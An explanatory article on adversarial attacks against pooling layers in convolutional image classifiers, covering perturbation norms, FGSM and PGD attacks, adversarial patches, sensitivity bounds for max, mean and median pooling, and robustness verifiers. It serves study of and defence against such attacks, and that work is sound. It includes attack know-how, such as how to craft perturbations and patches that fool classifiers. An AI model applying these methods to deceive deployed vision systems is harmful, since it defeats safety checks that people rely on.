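# Adversarial attacks on pooling in convolutional networks, and learned pooling as a defence

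## What does pooling select, and what does an attacker change?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, best known for classifying images, that passes an image through many layers of small filters and outputs a score for each class. Between the filter layers, many of these networks have pooling layers, which shrink the intermediate results by replacing each small block of numbers with a single number. Max pooling, a very common rule, keeps the largest number in each block and discards the rest. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong answer. An attacker who can alter the pixels can try to change which numbers max pooling keeps.

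### From pixels to feature maps

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel in a greyscale picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) in a colour one. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the products:

$$z_{i,j} = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{c,u,v}\; x_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}$$

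Here $x$ is the input, $c$ runs over its channels (the three colours, at the first layer), and $u$ and $v$ run over the rows and columns of the filter. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. For example, sliding a filter with two weights, −1 and 1, along the pixels 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, where the 1 marks the change from dark to light. The mirrored row 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 0, −1, 0.

The network then applies an activation function to each number separately, usually the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. It keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the −1 from the mirrored row becomes 0 and this filter responds to edges in one direction only. The grid of numbers that one filter produces from an image is called a feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, and each filter in the following layer runs over all 64 at once.

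### The pooling rules

A pooling layer slides a window, often 2×2, over each feature map separately. The stride is the number of positions the window moves at each step, so 2×2 windows with a stride of 2 cover the map without overlapping. The *Pooling* section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the output length along an axis of length $n$ as $\lfloor (n+2p-k)/s \rfloor + 1$, for a window of width $k$, a stride of $s$ and $p$ cells of padding at each end. With 2×2 windows, a stride of 2 and no padding, a 224×224 map becomes 112×112, which leaves a quarter of the values.

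For a window with entries $x_1,\dots,x_m$ the standard rules are

$$y_{\max}=\max_i x_i,\qquad y_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i,\qquad y_{\mathrm{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i .$$

Global pooling applies one of these rules to a window that covers the whole feature map, so each map becomes one number. For a map of height $H$ and width $W$, global average pooling is $\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}x_{i,j}$ and global max pooling is $\max_{i,j}x_{i,j}$.

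Suppose a 2×2 window holds 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Rule | Output | Share of the gradient sent back to 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.9 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average | 0.475 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| Sum | 1.9 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The last column shows how the gradient is divided among the four entries. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. Backpropagation computes it layer by layer from the output towards the input, in a step called the backward pass. In the max-pooled window, only the 0.9 affects the output, so it receives the whole gradient and the other three entries receive zero. Average pooling gives each entry a quarter. Attackers use the same backward pass but continue it to the pixels. For them, the zeros in the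 first row mean that three of the four routes through this window give no signal.

The position that holds the 0.9 is the winner of the window. The margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest values, here 0.2. If a change to the image lowers the 0.9 to 0.79 and raises the 0.7 to 0.81, the winner moves to another position, which is called a switch. The output falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, but it now comes from a different place in the image, and the gradient passes back through that place instead. How far an attacker can change the output value depends on the pooling rule.

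In max pooling, small changes to an entry have no effect on the output if the entry is not the maximum of any window. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which a 2×2 window moves one step at a time over a 3×3 map holding the numbers 0 to 8. The four outputs are 4, 5, 7 and 8, so small changes to the other five entries leave the output the same.

### Why networks pool, and where they still do

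Pooling shrinks the feature maps, which reduces computation in every later layer and lets each later filter cover a larger part of the original picture. The older motive was tolerance to small shifts. If a 4×4 map contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, max pooling in 2×2 blocks gives the same output when the 1 moves one column within its block, but the output changes when the 1 crosses into the neighbouring block. The layer therefore tolerates a one-pixel sideways shift from only half of the starting columns, much less than the shift invariance people sometimes credit to pooling. Average pooling behaves the same way here, but it outputs 0.25 where max pooling outputs 1, because it averages the isolated response with its three empty neighbours.

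Dive into Deep Learning traces pooling to Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 Neocognitron, whose pooling-like cells fired when a feature appeared anywhere in a small neighbourhood. An early form of max pooling appeared in speech recognition in 1990, and in 1999 Riesenhuber and Poggio proposed max pooling as a model of the visual cortex.

Shrinking a feature map can also distort it. Keeping every second number of the signal 1, 0, 1, 0 gives all ones, or all zeros if the signal shifts by one position. This distortion, called aliasing, occurs when sampling is too coarse for a signal's fine detail. It can affect any pooling or convolutional layer that moves in steps of two.

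Modern networks often use separate layers for the two jobs of pooling. Convolutions with a stride of 2, which evaluate the filter only at every second position, do much of the shrinking in the middle of the network. Their weights, which set how much each entry counts, are learned in training. Average pooling is a special case of a strided convolution, on a single channel with all four weights fixed at ¼. Global average pooling then comes just before the classifier. A network built this way may contain no max pooling, in which case an attack that depends on switches can't be used, although the attacker can still change the numbers that go into the final mean.

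There is also a family of rules between max and average. Softmax pooling takes a weighted average in which larger entries get exponentially more weight:

$$y_\tau=\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j/\tau}}$$

With the temperature $\tau$ at 0.1, the example window gives about 0.875, close to the maximum. At $\tau=1$ it gives about 0.585. The rule approaches max pooling as $\tau$ shrinks towards zero and average pooling as $\tau$ grows without limit. If training sets $\tau$, this is a simple case of learned pooling, in which trained parameters determine how values are combined. Attention is also a weighted average, with weights that the network computes from the input, usually by scoring each item and passing the scores through the same softmax. Attention pooling uses such weights to combine the entries of a feature map, so an attacker who controls the input can target the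 weights as well as the values.

### What the attacker may change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $l$. Formally, they minimised $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$, with every pixel of $x+r$ between 0 and 1. The method produced pictures that looked unchanged but that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, labelled "ostrich". The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a picture of a panda and a near-identical copy that gets an incorrect label.

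An attacker makes a small change $\delta$ to the image, with its size measured in a stated norm. The choice of norm determines what kind of attack is possible. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size $\delta$ may have in that norm.

Under the L∞ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$, the attacker may alter every pixel, each by at most $\varepsilon$. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested most of the CIFAR-10 defences they studied at $\varepsilon=0.031$, about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. (CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes.) The L2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, limits the overall length of the change and leaves the attacker free to spread or concentrate it. Very different changes can therefore have nearly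 the same L2 length. Moving each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 gives a length of 1.72, and turning one black pixel white gives 1.73. The first changes nearly every pooling window slightly, while the second puts a very large change into a handful of them.

Some attacks explicitly limit the change to a few pixels. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, maximise the score of a wrong class subject to $\|\delta\|_0\le d$, where the L0 "norm" counts altered pixels. They set $d$ to 1, 3 or 5 and let each chosen pixel change by any amount. A patch attack can change a whole region. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced part of the image and trained the replacement over many pictures, positions, sizes and rotations, so that a single printed sticker would work in scenes the attacker had never photographed.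 The patch is easy to see, but Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without a person checking each input, so the attacker has little reason to hide it from people in those cases.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the architecture and the training data. White-box attackers can compute gradients. Black-box attackers can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, which sometimes include confidence scores and sometimes only the final label. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

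A transfer attack needs no queries. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. This works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, though early results varied widely. Szegedy and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, examples made for one small network fooled a slightly larger one of the same type only 6.6% of the time. Examples made for a heavily regularised linear classifier fooled the larger network 47% of the time, but they were more than twice as distorted.

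### Finding the change, and defending against it

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the simplest white-box attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the pixels, keep only its sign, and move every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

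where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the true label. It seems odd that one crude step should be enough. Their explanation is that small changes add up. If a unit takes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, then shifting each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon=0.007$, made-up weights averaging 0.01 and the 150,528 numbers of a 224×224 colour image, the sum rises by about 10.5, although no pixel has moved visibly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.25$ drove the error of one of their networks to 89.4%.

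Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of changes the budget allows, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an L∞ budget this just means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Because PGD computes a fresh gradient at every step, it can follow a switch in a max pooling window after the switch has happened. FGSM has only the winners of the original image to go by.

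Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence but not proof, and Robey (2024) notes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the worst case.

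Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. During training, an attack searches for a damaging change to each image, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to classify the damaged image correctly. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

with PGD standing in for the inner maximum. Success is a matter of robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In 2017 their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks, a gap that shows why a robustness figure means little without the attack beside it. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence themselves the following year and arrived at 47%. Robey still describes adversarial training as the most effective approach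 in practice. It is expensive, since every training step contains an attack, and NIST adds that it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

Most other defences of that period fared much worse, often because of gradient masking. A masked network still has adversarial examples, but it looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven depended on masking. They broke six completely and one in part. Some of the defences contained operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes metrics for it. This seems the right way to think about a layer like max pooling, which blocks some gradient routes and leaves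 others open.

A robustness evaluation is probably flawed if a one-step attack beats PGD, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random guessing within the perturbation budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. The attack's success rate should also rise as the budget grows, and reach 100% when the attacker can change the image without limit.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. For layers with bad gradients, Athalye and colleagues run the network unchanged in the forward pass and replace the layer with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Softmax pooling would be a natural stand-in for max pooling. The forward pass still picks the 0.9, but the 0.7 now gets some gradient too. Defenders' own adaptive tests are often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues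 (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had tried to evaluate them adaptively, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated, so a new pooling layer needs an attack built specifically for it.

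## How far can an attacker move a pooled value?

Suppose a pooling window holds the entries $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an attacker adds $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ to them. How far the output moves depends on the pooling rule and on the norm that limits $\delta$. Real attackers change pixels, and the filters between the pixels and the window can enlarge the change. It is easier to start with the pooling step alone, so for now $\varepsilon$ limits the change to the window's entries.

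Sensitivity of this kind has a standard measure, the Lipschitz constant. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, define it as the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs $x$ and $x'$. Some papers use the term for any number that satisfies the inequality, so a published "Lipschitz constant" may be larger than it needs to be.

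### Max and mean in three norms

After the attacker's change, no entry can exceed the old maximum by more than the largest $|\delta_i|$, and the old winner cannot fall below it by more than that. Hence

$$\big|\max_i(x_i+\delta_i)-\max_i x_i\big|\le\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_1 .$$

An attacker who raises only the winner reaches this limit in all three norms, so the constant of max pooling is 1 in each of them. For the mean,

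$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\delta_i\Big|\le\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{n}\le\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt n}\le\|\delta\|_\infty ,$$

and adding the same amount to every entry turns all three inequalities into equalities.

| Rule, window of $n$ entries | L∞ constant | L2 constant | L1 constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ |
| Sum | $n$ | $\sqrt n$ | 1 |

An attacker with an L∞ budget can move a max-pooled value exactly as far as a mean-pooled one. The two rules differ only when the budget limits the total change across the window. With an L2 budget and a 2×2 window, for example, the attacker can move the max by up to the full budget and the mean by up to half of it.

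*Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016) gives the same L2 constant for max pooling, and $\sqrt n\,\max_k|\alpha_k|$ for an average with weights $\alpha_k$. With equal weights this is $1/\sqrt n$, which matches the value in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022). The formula is only an upper bound when the weights are unequal, because the exact constant is the L2 length of the weight vector. If training produces fixed, non-negative weights that add up to 1, the exact constant therefore lies between $1/\sqrt n$ and 1, and it approaches 1 as the weight concentrates on a single entry.

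Softmax pooling runs from the mean to the maximum as its temperature $\tau$ falls, but it can be more sensitive than either. Its derivative with respect to entry $i$ is $p_i\,(1+(x_i-y)/\tau)$, where $p_i$ is that entry's weight and $y$ is the output. For the window 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 at $\tau=0.1$, the derivatives are about 1.096, −0.090, −0.005 and −0.002. Raising the 0.9 increases both its value and its weight, and lowering the other entries shifts more weight onto it. An attacker with a small L∞ budget $\varepsilon$ can therefore move this output by about $1.19\,\varepsilon$.

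Average pooling's smaller constant in the L2 column helps mainly when the feature fills the window, because averaging shrinks an isolated response more than it shrinks the attack on it. If the window holds 1, 0, 0, 0, an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can double the mean from 0.25 to 0.5 by spreading the change evenly, but can raise the maximum by at most half, from 1 to 1.5. If the window holds four ones, the same budget can raise the mean by at most a quarter and the maximum again by half. Later layers can also reduce the advantage of average pooling by multiplying the pooled values back up.

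### Raising a maximum and lowering it

Changing a single entry can raise a maximum by any amount but can lower it by no more than the margin between the two largest entries, a difference that the constant of 1 does not show. In the window 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, an attacker who raises the 0.1 to 1.5 increases the maximum by 0.6, from 0.9 to 1.5, and the mean by 0.35, from 0.475 to 0.825. Lowering only the 0.9 can bring the maximum down no further than 0.7, so an attacker who wants to reach 0.6 has to lower the 0.7 as well.

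ReLU outputs cannot fall below zero, which also limits how far an attacker can lower the mean. Setting the 0.9 to zero lowers the mean by 0.225 and the maximum by 0.2, so the two pooling rules are about equally vulnerable to this change.

To lower a maximum to $t$, an attacker must lower every entry above $t$, and the smallest change that does this has L2 length $\sqrt{\sum_i\max(0,x_i-t)^2}$. For $t=0.6$ this is 0.316, slightly more than the 0.3 needed to raise the maximum by the same amount. The gap is larger when the window is flat. With four equal entries, lowering the maximum by $d$ requires a change of length $2d$, the same as lowering the mean by $d$, while raising the maximum still requires only $d$. An attacker therefore needs a smaller change to create a false response in a max-pooled window than to erase a real one that fills it.

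### When the winner changes

Under an L∞ budget, the quickest way to change the winner is to lower it by $\varepsilon$ and raise the runner-up by $\varepsilon$. This closes a margin of $m$ by $2\varepsilon$, so a switch is possible only if

$$m\le 2\varepsilon,$$

with a tie when the two sides are equal. Under an L2 budget the attacker again splits the work between the two entries, moving each by $m/2$, and the condition becomes $m\le\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. Under an L1 budget it is $m\le\varepsilon$. More generally, under L∞ the entries that can win are those within $2\varepsilon$ of the largest. In the example window the 0.7 becomes a contender at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the 0.2 at 0.35 and the 0.1 at 0.4. How many windows in a trained network have margins this small is a matter for measurement.

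The output of max pooling does not jump when a different entry becomes the largest, because the two entries are equal at the switch. If the attacker lowers the 0.9 and raises the 0.7 by the same growing amount $t$, the output is $\max(0.9-t,\;0.7+t)$. It follows the first entry down from 0.9 to 0.8, where the two meet at $t=0.1$, and then follows the second entry up. The slope changes abruptly at that point, from $-1$ to $+1$.

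The next layer receives only the pooled number, without its position in the window, so changing which value is largest helps an attacker only if they can then push the new largest value further than the old one. A network that also passes on the position, as some image-segmentation networks do to undo the pooling later, is more vulnerable, because the position jumps when a different value becomes the largest.

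### A few entries, changed without limit

Lipschitz constants are a poor guide when an attacker can change a few entries by any amount. The breakdown point, a measure from robust statistics, suits this case. It is the smallest share of entries that an attacker must replace, with values of their choosing, to move the output arbitrarily far. For the mean and the maximum, replacing one of the $n$ entries is enough. For the median, the attacker must replace about half, such as two of four or five of nine.

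| Rule | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1 becomes 1.5 | 0.1 becomes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.9 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Mean | 0.475 | 0.825 | 25.45 |
| Median | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Changing the 0.1 to 1.5 moves both the median and the mean by 0.35. Raising that entry further moves the mean but not the median, because the good entries limit how far one bad entry can push the median. The maximum's breakdown point depends on the direction of the attack. An attacker can drive the maximum up without limit by changing one entry, but has to change all $n$ to drive it down without limit.

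A high breakdown point does not protect against small changes spread over the whole window. If an attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to every entry, the median rises by $\varepsilon$, and with an odd number of entries its L2 constant is 1, the same as for the maximum. The assumption that values are unlimited is also a simplification. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so the edge filter with weights −1 and 1 cannot output more than 1.

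Window size also matters. All but the smallest patches cover many 2×2 windows completely, and an attacker who controls a whole window can set its median to any value. Median pooling makes more sense as global pooling, because on a 7×7 map an attacker must control 25 of the 49 entries to do the same, although by that depth each pixel usually influences many entries. We need experiments to tell whether any of this helps a trained network.

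### Overlapping windows and the layers before them

So far each input entry has belonged to a single window, as happens when the window width equals the stride. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) notes that the two are commonly equal, in which case a whole max pooling layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each window's output changes by no more than the L2 norm of the change inside that window, and summing the squares across windows gives the same bound for the whole layer.

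If the windows overlap, one entry can be the maximum in several of them. For example, if a 3×3 map has its largest value in the centre and is pooled with 2×2 windows at a stride of 1, all four windows contain the centre. Raising it by $d$ therefore raises four outputs by $d$, and the L2 length of the output change is $\sqrt{4d^2}=2d$. For windows of width $k$ and a stride of $s$, Avant and Morgansen give the constant as $\sqrt{n_{\max}}$, where $n_{\max}=\lceil k/s\rceil^2$ is the largest number of windows that can share an entry. AlexNet uses 3×3 windows with a stride of 2, so each of its three max pooling layers has a constant of 2, and together they contribute a factor of 8 to a bound on the whole network. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) refines the count for small maps. For instance, an 8×8 window fits only once into an 8×8 map, so no windows overlap, whatever the stride.

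Overlap also raises the bound for average pooling. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) gives the bound as $\lceil k/s\rceil/k$, which is ⅔ for windows like AlexNet's. Overlap doesn't help an L∞ attacker at this step, because each output still moves by at most $\varepsilon$.

The filters before the pooling layer matter more, because small pixel changes add up in a weighted sum, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. With a 3×3 filter on a colour image, whose 27 weights have an average size of 0.1, a pixel budget of 0.031 allows a change of up to about 0.084 on the feature map, so an attacker can cause switches at margins up to about 0.167. The example window's margin of 0.2 is slightly too large for a switch. ReLU doesn't enlarge the change, but the next filter multiplies it again.

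Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid but usually very loose bound for the network. Johnson and Rim (2026) explain in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that the product is exact only if each layer's most amplified output points in the direction that the next layer amplifies most, which generally doesn't happen. Avant and Morgansen get bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter for the early convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG-16 by computing local constants, which only have to hold near one image.

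Neighbouring entries also share pixels, which can make a switch harder than the $2\varepsilon$ rule suggests. Suppose a filter with weights ½ and ½ blurs the pixels 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 into the entries 0.9 and 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can move either entry by up to $\varepsilon$. But the middle pixel contributes equally to both entries, so their difference depends only on the two outer pixels, and the attacker can change it by at most $\varepsilon$. A budget of 0.15 therefore cannot switch this pair, even though the margin of 0.2 is below $2\varepsilon=0.3$. Sharing a pixel does not limit the attacker in this way for the edge filter with weights −1 and 1, because the shared pixel enters the two outputs with opposite signs. The attacker can move both outputs by the full amount in opposite directions.

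### Proving that no attack exists

A better attack might succeed where another failed, so programs called verifiers try to prove that no change within the budget alters the predicted class. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an image's true safe radius, up to which no adversarial example exists, from its certified radius, the part that a verifier can prove safe. Computing the true radius is NP-complete even for simple fully connected ReLU networks, so exact methods can take exponential time. Most practical verifiers compute a smaller radius instead.

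Verifiers first compute a range $[l_i,u_i]$ for every number in the network, given the budget. If one entry of a pooling window has a lower limit above the upper limits of all the others, it is certain to be the maximum, and the verifier can replace the whole window with that entry without losing precision. With a budget of 0.05 on the entries, the 0.9 in the example window ranges from 0.85 to 0.95 and the 0.7 from 0.65 to 0.75, so the 0.9 entry is always the largest. The ranges stay apart exactly when the margin exceeds $2\varepsilon$, which is the reverse of the switch condition. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same test. *CNN-Cert* (2018) and *Debona* (2020) also discard individual entries that some other entry always exceeds, even when it is still uncertain which entry is the maximum.

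With a budget of 0.15 the ranges become 0.75 to 1.05 and 0.55 to 0.85. The last two entries can't win, but either of the first two might. A verifier can treat this exactly by adding a yes-or-no variable for each entry to record whether it wins. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) writes $y=\max_i x_i$ as

$$y\ge x_i,\qquad y\le x_i+(u_{\max}-l_i)(1-b_i),\qquad \sum_i b_i=1,\qquad b_i\in\{0,1\},$$

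where $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on all the entries. The constraint is tight for the entry with $b_i=1$ and has no effect for the rest. The trouble is the number of variables. A layer with 64 feature maps of 28×28 has 50,176 entries, each of which needs a variable unless the ranges have already ruled it out. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-Reluplex*, extend another solver-based verifier, Reluplex, to convolution and pooling layers, and they test it on MNIST.

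The alternative is to bound the maximum above and below with linear expressions. A verifier can substitute these into one another back to the pixels, so that shared terms cancel. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), who introduced the verifier DeepPoly, illustrate this with a tiny network whose two output scores range from 1 to 5.5 and from 0 to 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish which score is larger. Substituting back to the inputs shows that the first score minus the second always lies between 1 and 4, so the first is always larger.

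For a max pooling window without a certain winner, DeepPoly picks the entry $x_k$ with the highest lower limit and uses

$$x_k\;\le\;y\;\le\;\max_j u_j .$$

In the example this gives $x_1\le y\le 1.05$, where $x_1$ is the entry that started at 0.9. Both bounds are correct, but the upper one is a constant. If the attacker lowers the first two entries to 0.75 and 0.55, the true maximum is 0.75, but the upper bound is still 1.05. The constant also leaves the verifier no variables to substitute for, so terms from earlier layers can't cancel.

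Xiao and colleagues replace the constant by a sloping bound in their verifier MaxLin. Let $x_i$ be the entry with the highest upper limit and $u_j$ the second-highest upper limit. Then

$$y\;\le\;\frac{u_i-u_j}{u_i-l_i}\,(x_i-l_i)+u_j .$$

In the example, MaxLin's upper bound has a slope of ⅔, rising from 0.85 at $x_1=0.75$ to 1.05 at $x_1=1.05$. Halfway between, at $x_1=0.9$, it is 0.95, while DeepPoly's is 1.05. For the lower bound, MaxLin uses the entry whose range has the highest midpoint.

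An earlier verifier, Ti-Lin, from *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022), had the tightest linear bounds for max pooling on its own. MaxLin improves on them because pooling usually follows a ReLU, which the verifier also encloses between two lines, and the tightest bounds for each step separately may not be the tightest for the two together. Xiao and colleagues prove that MaxLin's upper bound is the tightest for the pair if the verifier uses the standard upper line for the ReLU.

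Xiao and colleagues report large gains for MaxLin, the largest on a five-layer MNIST network, where the average certified L∞ radius is 0.0129 with CNN-Cert's pooling bounds, 0.0182 with Ti-Lin's and 0.0271 with MaxLin's. On CIFAR-10 networks, MaxLin beats Ti-Lin by 14 to 21% under L∞, but it beats 3DCertify, a slower verifier that searches for a good upper bound, by only 2 to 6%. On one MNIST network, 3DCertify does slightly better than MaxLin. Most of these averages use ten images per network, which Xiao and colleagues defend by citing an earlier finding that ten images give about the same average as a thousand.

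The certified radii are tiny. On the CIFAR-10 networks tested within CNN-Cert, MaxLin certifies L∞ changes between 0.00085 and 0.00169. One brightness level in an ordinary image file is 0.0039, so the average certificate covers less than half a level, and the usual attack budget of 0.031 is at least 18 times larger. The networks may well withstand larger changes than these, because a certified radius is only what the verifier could prove.

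Larger pools seem to be harder still. PointNet is a network that classifies a three-dimensional shape from a set of points and applies global max pooling over all of them. Xiao and colleagues tried to certify PointNets of several sizes at a budget of 0.005, with these results:

| Points in the input | DeepPoly | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.7% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 32 | 54.9% | 58.5% | 64.6% |
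| 64 | 32.6% | 36.1% | 47.7% |
| 128 | 4.6% | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| 256 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 4.5% |

With more points, every pool has more values that could be the maximum, so the bounds are looser. The attacker also has more coordinates to move, and each row comes from a separately trained network, so the decline is not all due to pooling.

Average pooling doesn't need these methods because it is linear, and a verifier can handle it without losing precision. A max-pooled network may therefore get a smaller certified radius than an average-pooled one even if the two are equally hard to attack, which makes certified radii a doubtful way to compare pooling rules.

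### Writing a maximum with ReLUs

There is also a way to remove max pooling from a network without changing what the network computes. For any two numbers,

$$\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

The ReLU adds the difference if $b$ is larger and nothing otherwise. Max pooling over four entries needs three such comparisons. The first two each compare a pair of entries, and the third compares the larger values from those pairs.

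*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* uses $\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ so that a verifier built for ReLUs can handle pooling. In a plain layered network, the $a$ outside the ReLU has to pass through the next layer's ReLUs, which would turn it into zero if it were negative. The 2019 method prevents this by shifting $a$ by a precomputed lower bound so that it can't be negative. Johnson and Rim need no bound because they use $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$, which holds for every $a$. Each comparison then takes three ReLUs, or two if the entries are known to be non-negative, as they are after a ReLU.

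2×2 pooling can be rewritten exactly as two extra ReLU layers, without retraining. For a layer with $C$ feature maps of height $H$ and width $W$, these have $\tfrac32CHW$ and $\tfrac34CHW$ units, or $\tfrac94CHW$ in total, compared with the $CHW$ numbers that enter the layer. The smaller version needs $\tfrac32CHW$ in total. In Johnson and Rim's MNIST network, which has two pooling layers, this adds 169,344 units.

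The rewritten form doesn't remove the verifier's problem, however. For two entries with known ranges, the standard upper line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ gives a bound on the maximum that is exactly as loose as MaxLin's when averaged over the ranges. At the centre of the ranges, both bounds equal $(u_a+u_b)/2$, which is 0.95 in the example. The rewritten form helps when the verifier calculates the range of $b-a$ directly from the pixels. In the blurred pair above, the entries' separate ranges overlap at a budget of 0.15, but $b-a$ cannot change sign, so the verifier can prove that the same entry is always larger.

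Johnson and Rim need the rewriting for a different purpose. They want to find the directions in which a network is most sensitive without computing gradients with respect to the pixels. Near any given image, a ReLU network acts as a chain of matrices, with each ReLU layer keeping some numbers and zeroing the rest. For that image, they write each ReLU layer as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=(I-vv^{\top})\,z,$$

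where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and $v$ is a vector of length 1 that depends on $z$. The formula comes from a Householder reflection, a mirror image taken across a plane. The term $vv^{\top}$ has rank one, meaning that it acts along a single direction. Multiplying out the chain gives the low-rank Householder expansion, in which the network is a fixed linear part plus a correction that involves only as many directions as there are ReLU layers. Carrying $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-z$ back through the transposed weights turns each of these into a direction in the image. Max pooling doesn't fit this form until it has been turned into ReLUs. Once it has, a switch is just another ReLU turning on or off.

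Johnson and Rim's network has seven such directions, four of which come from the two pooling layers. AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, fooled the undefended network on 28.0% of the test images when the change could be up to a tenth of the image's own L2 length. When they removed the part of each attack along the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.2%. Removing seven random directions instead left it at 25.4%. The drop to 9.2% is large for seven of an MNIST image's 784 dimensions, but because all seven directions were removed together, the test doesn't show how much of it is due to pooling.

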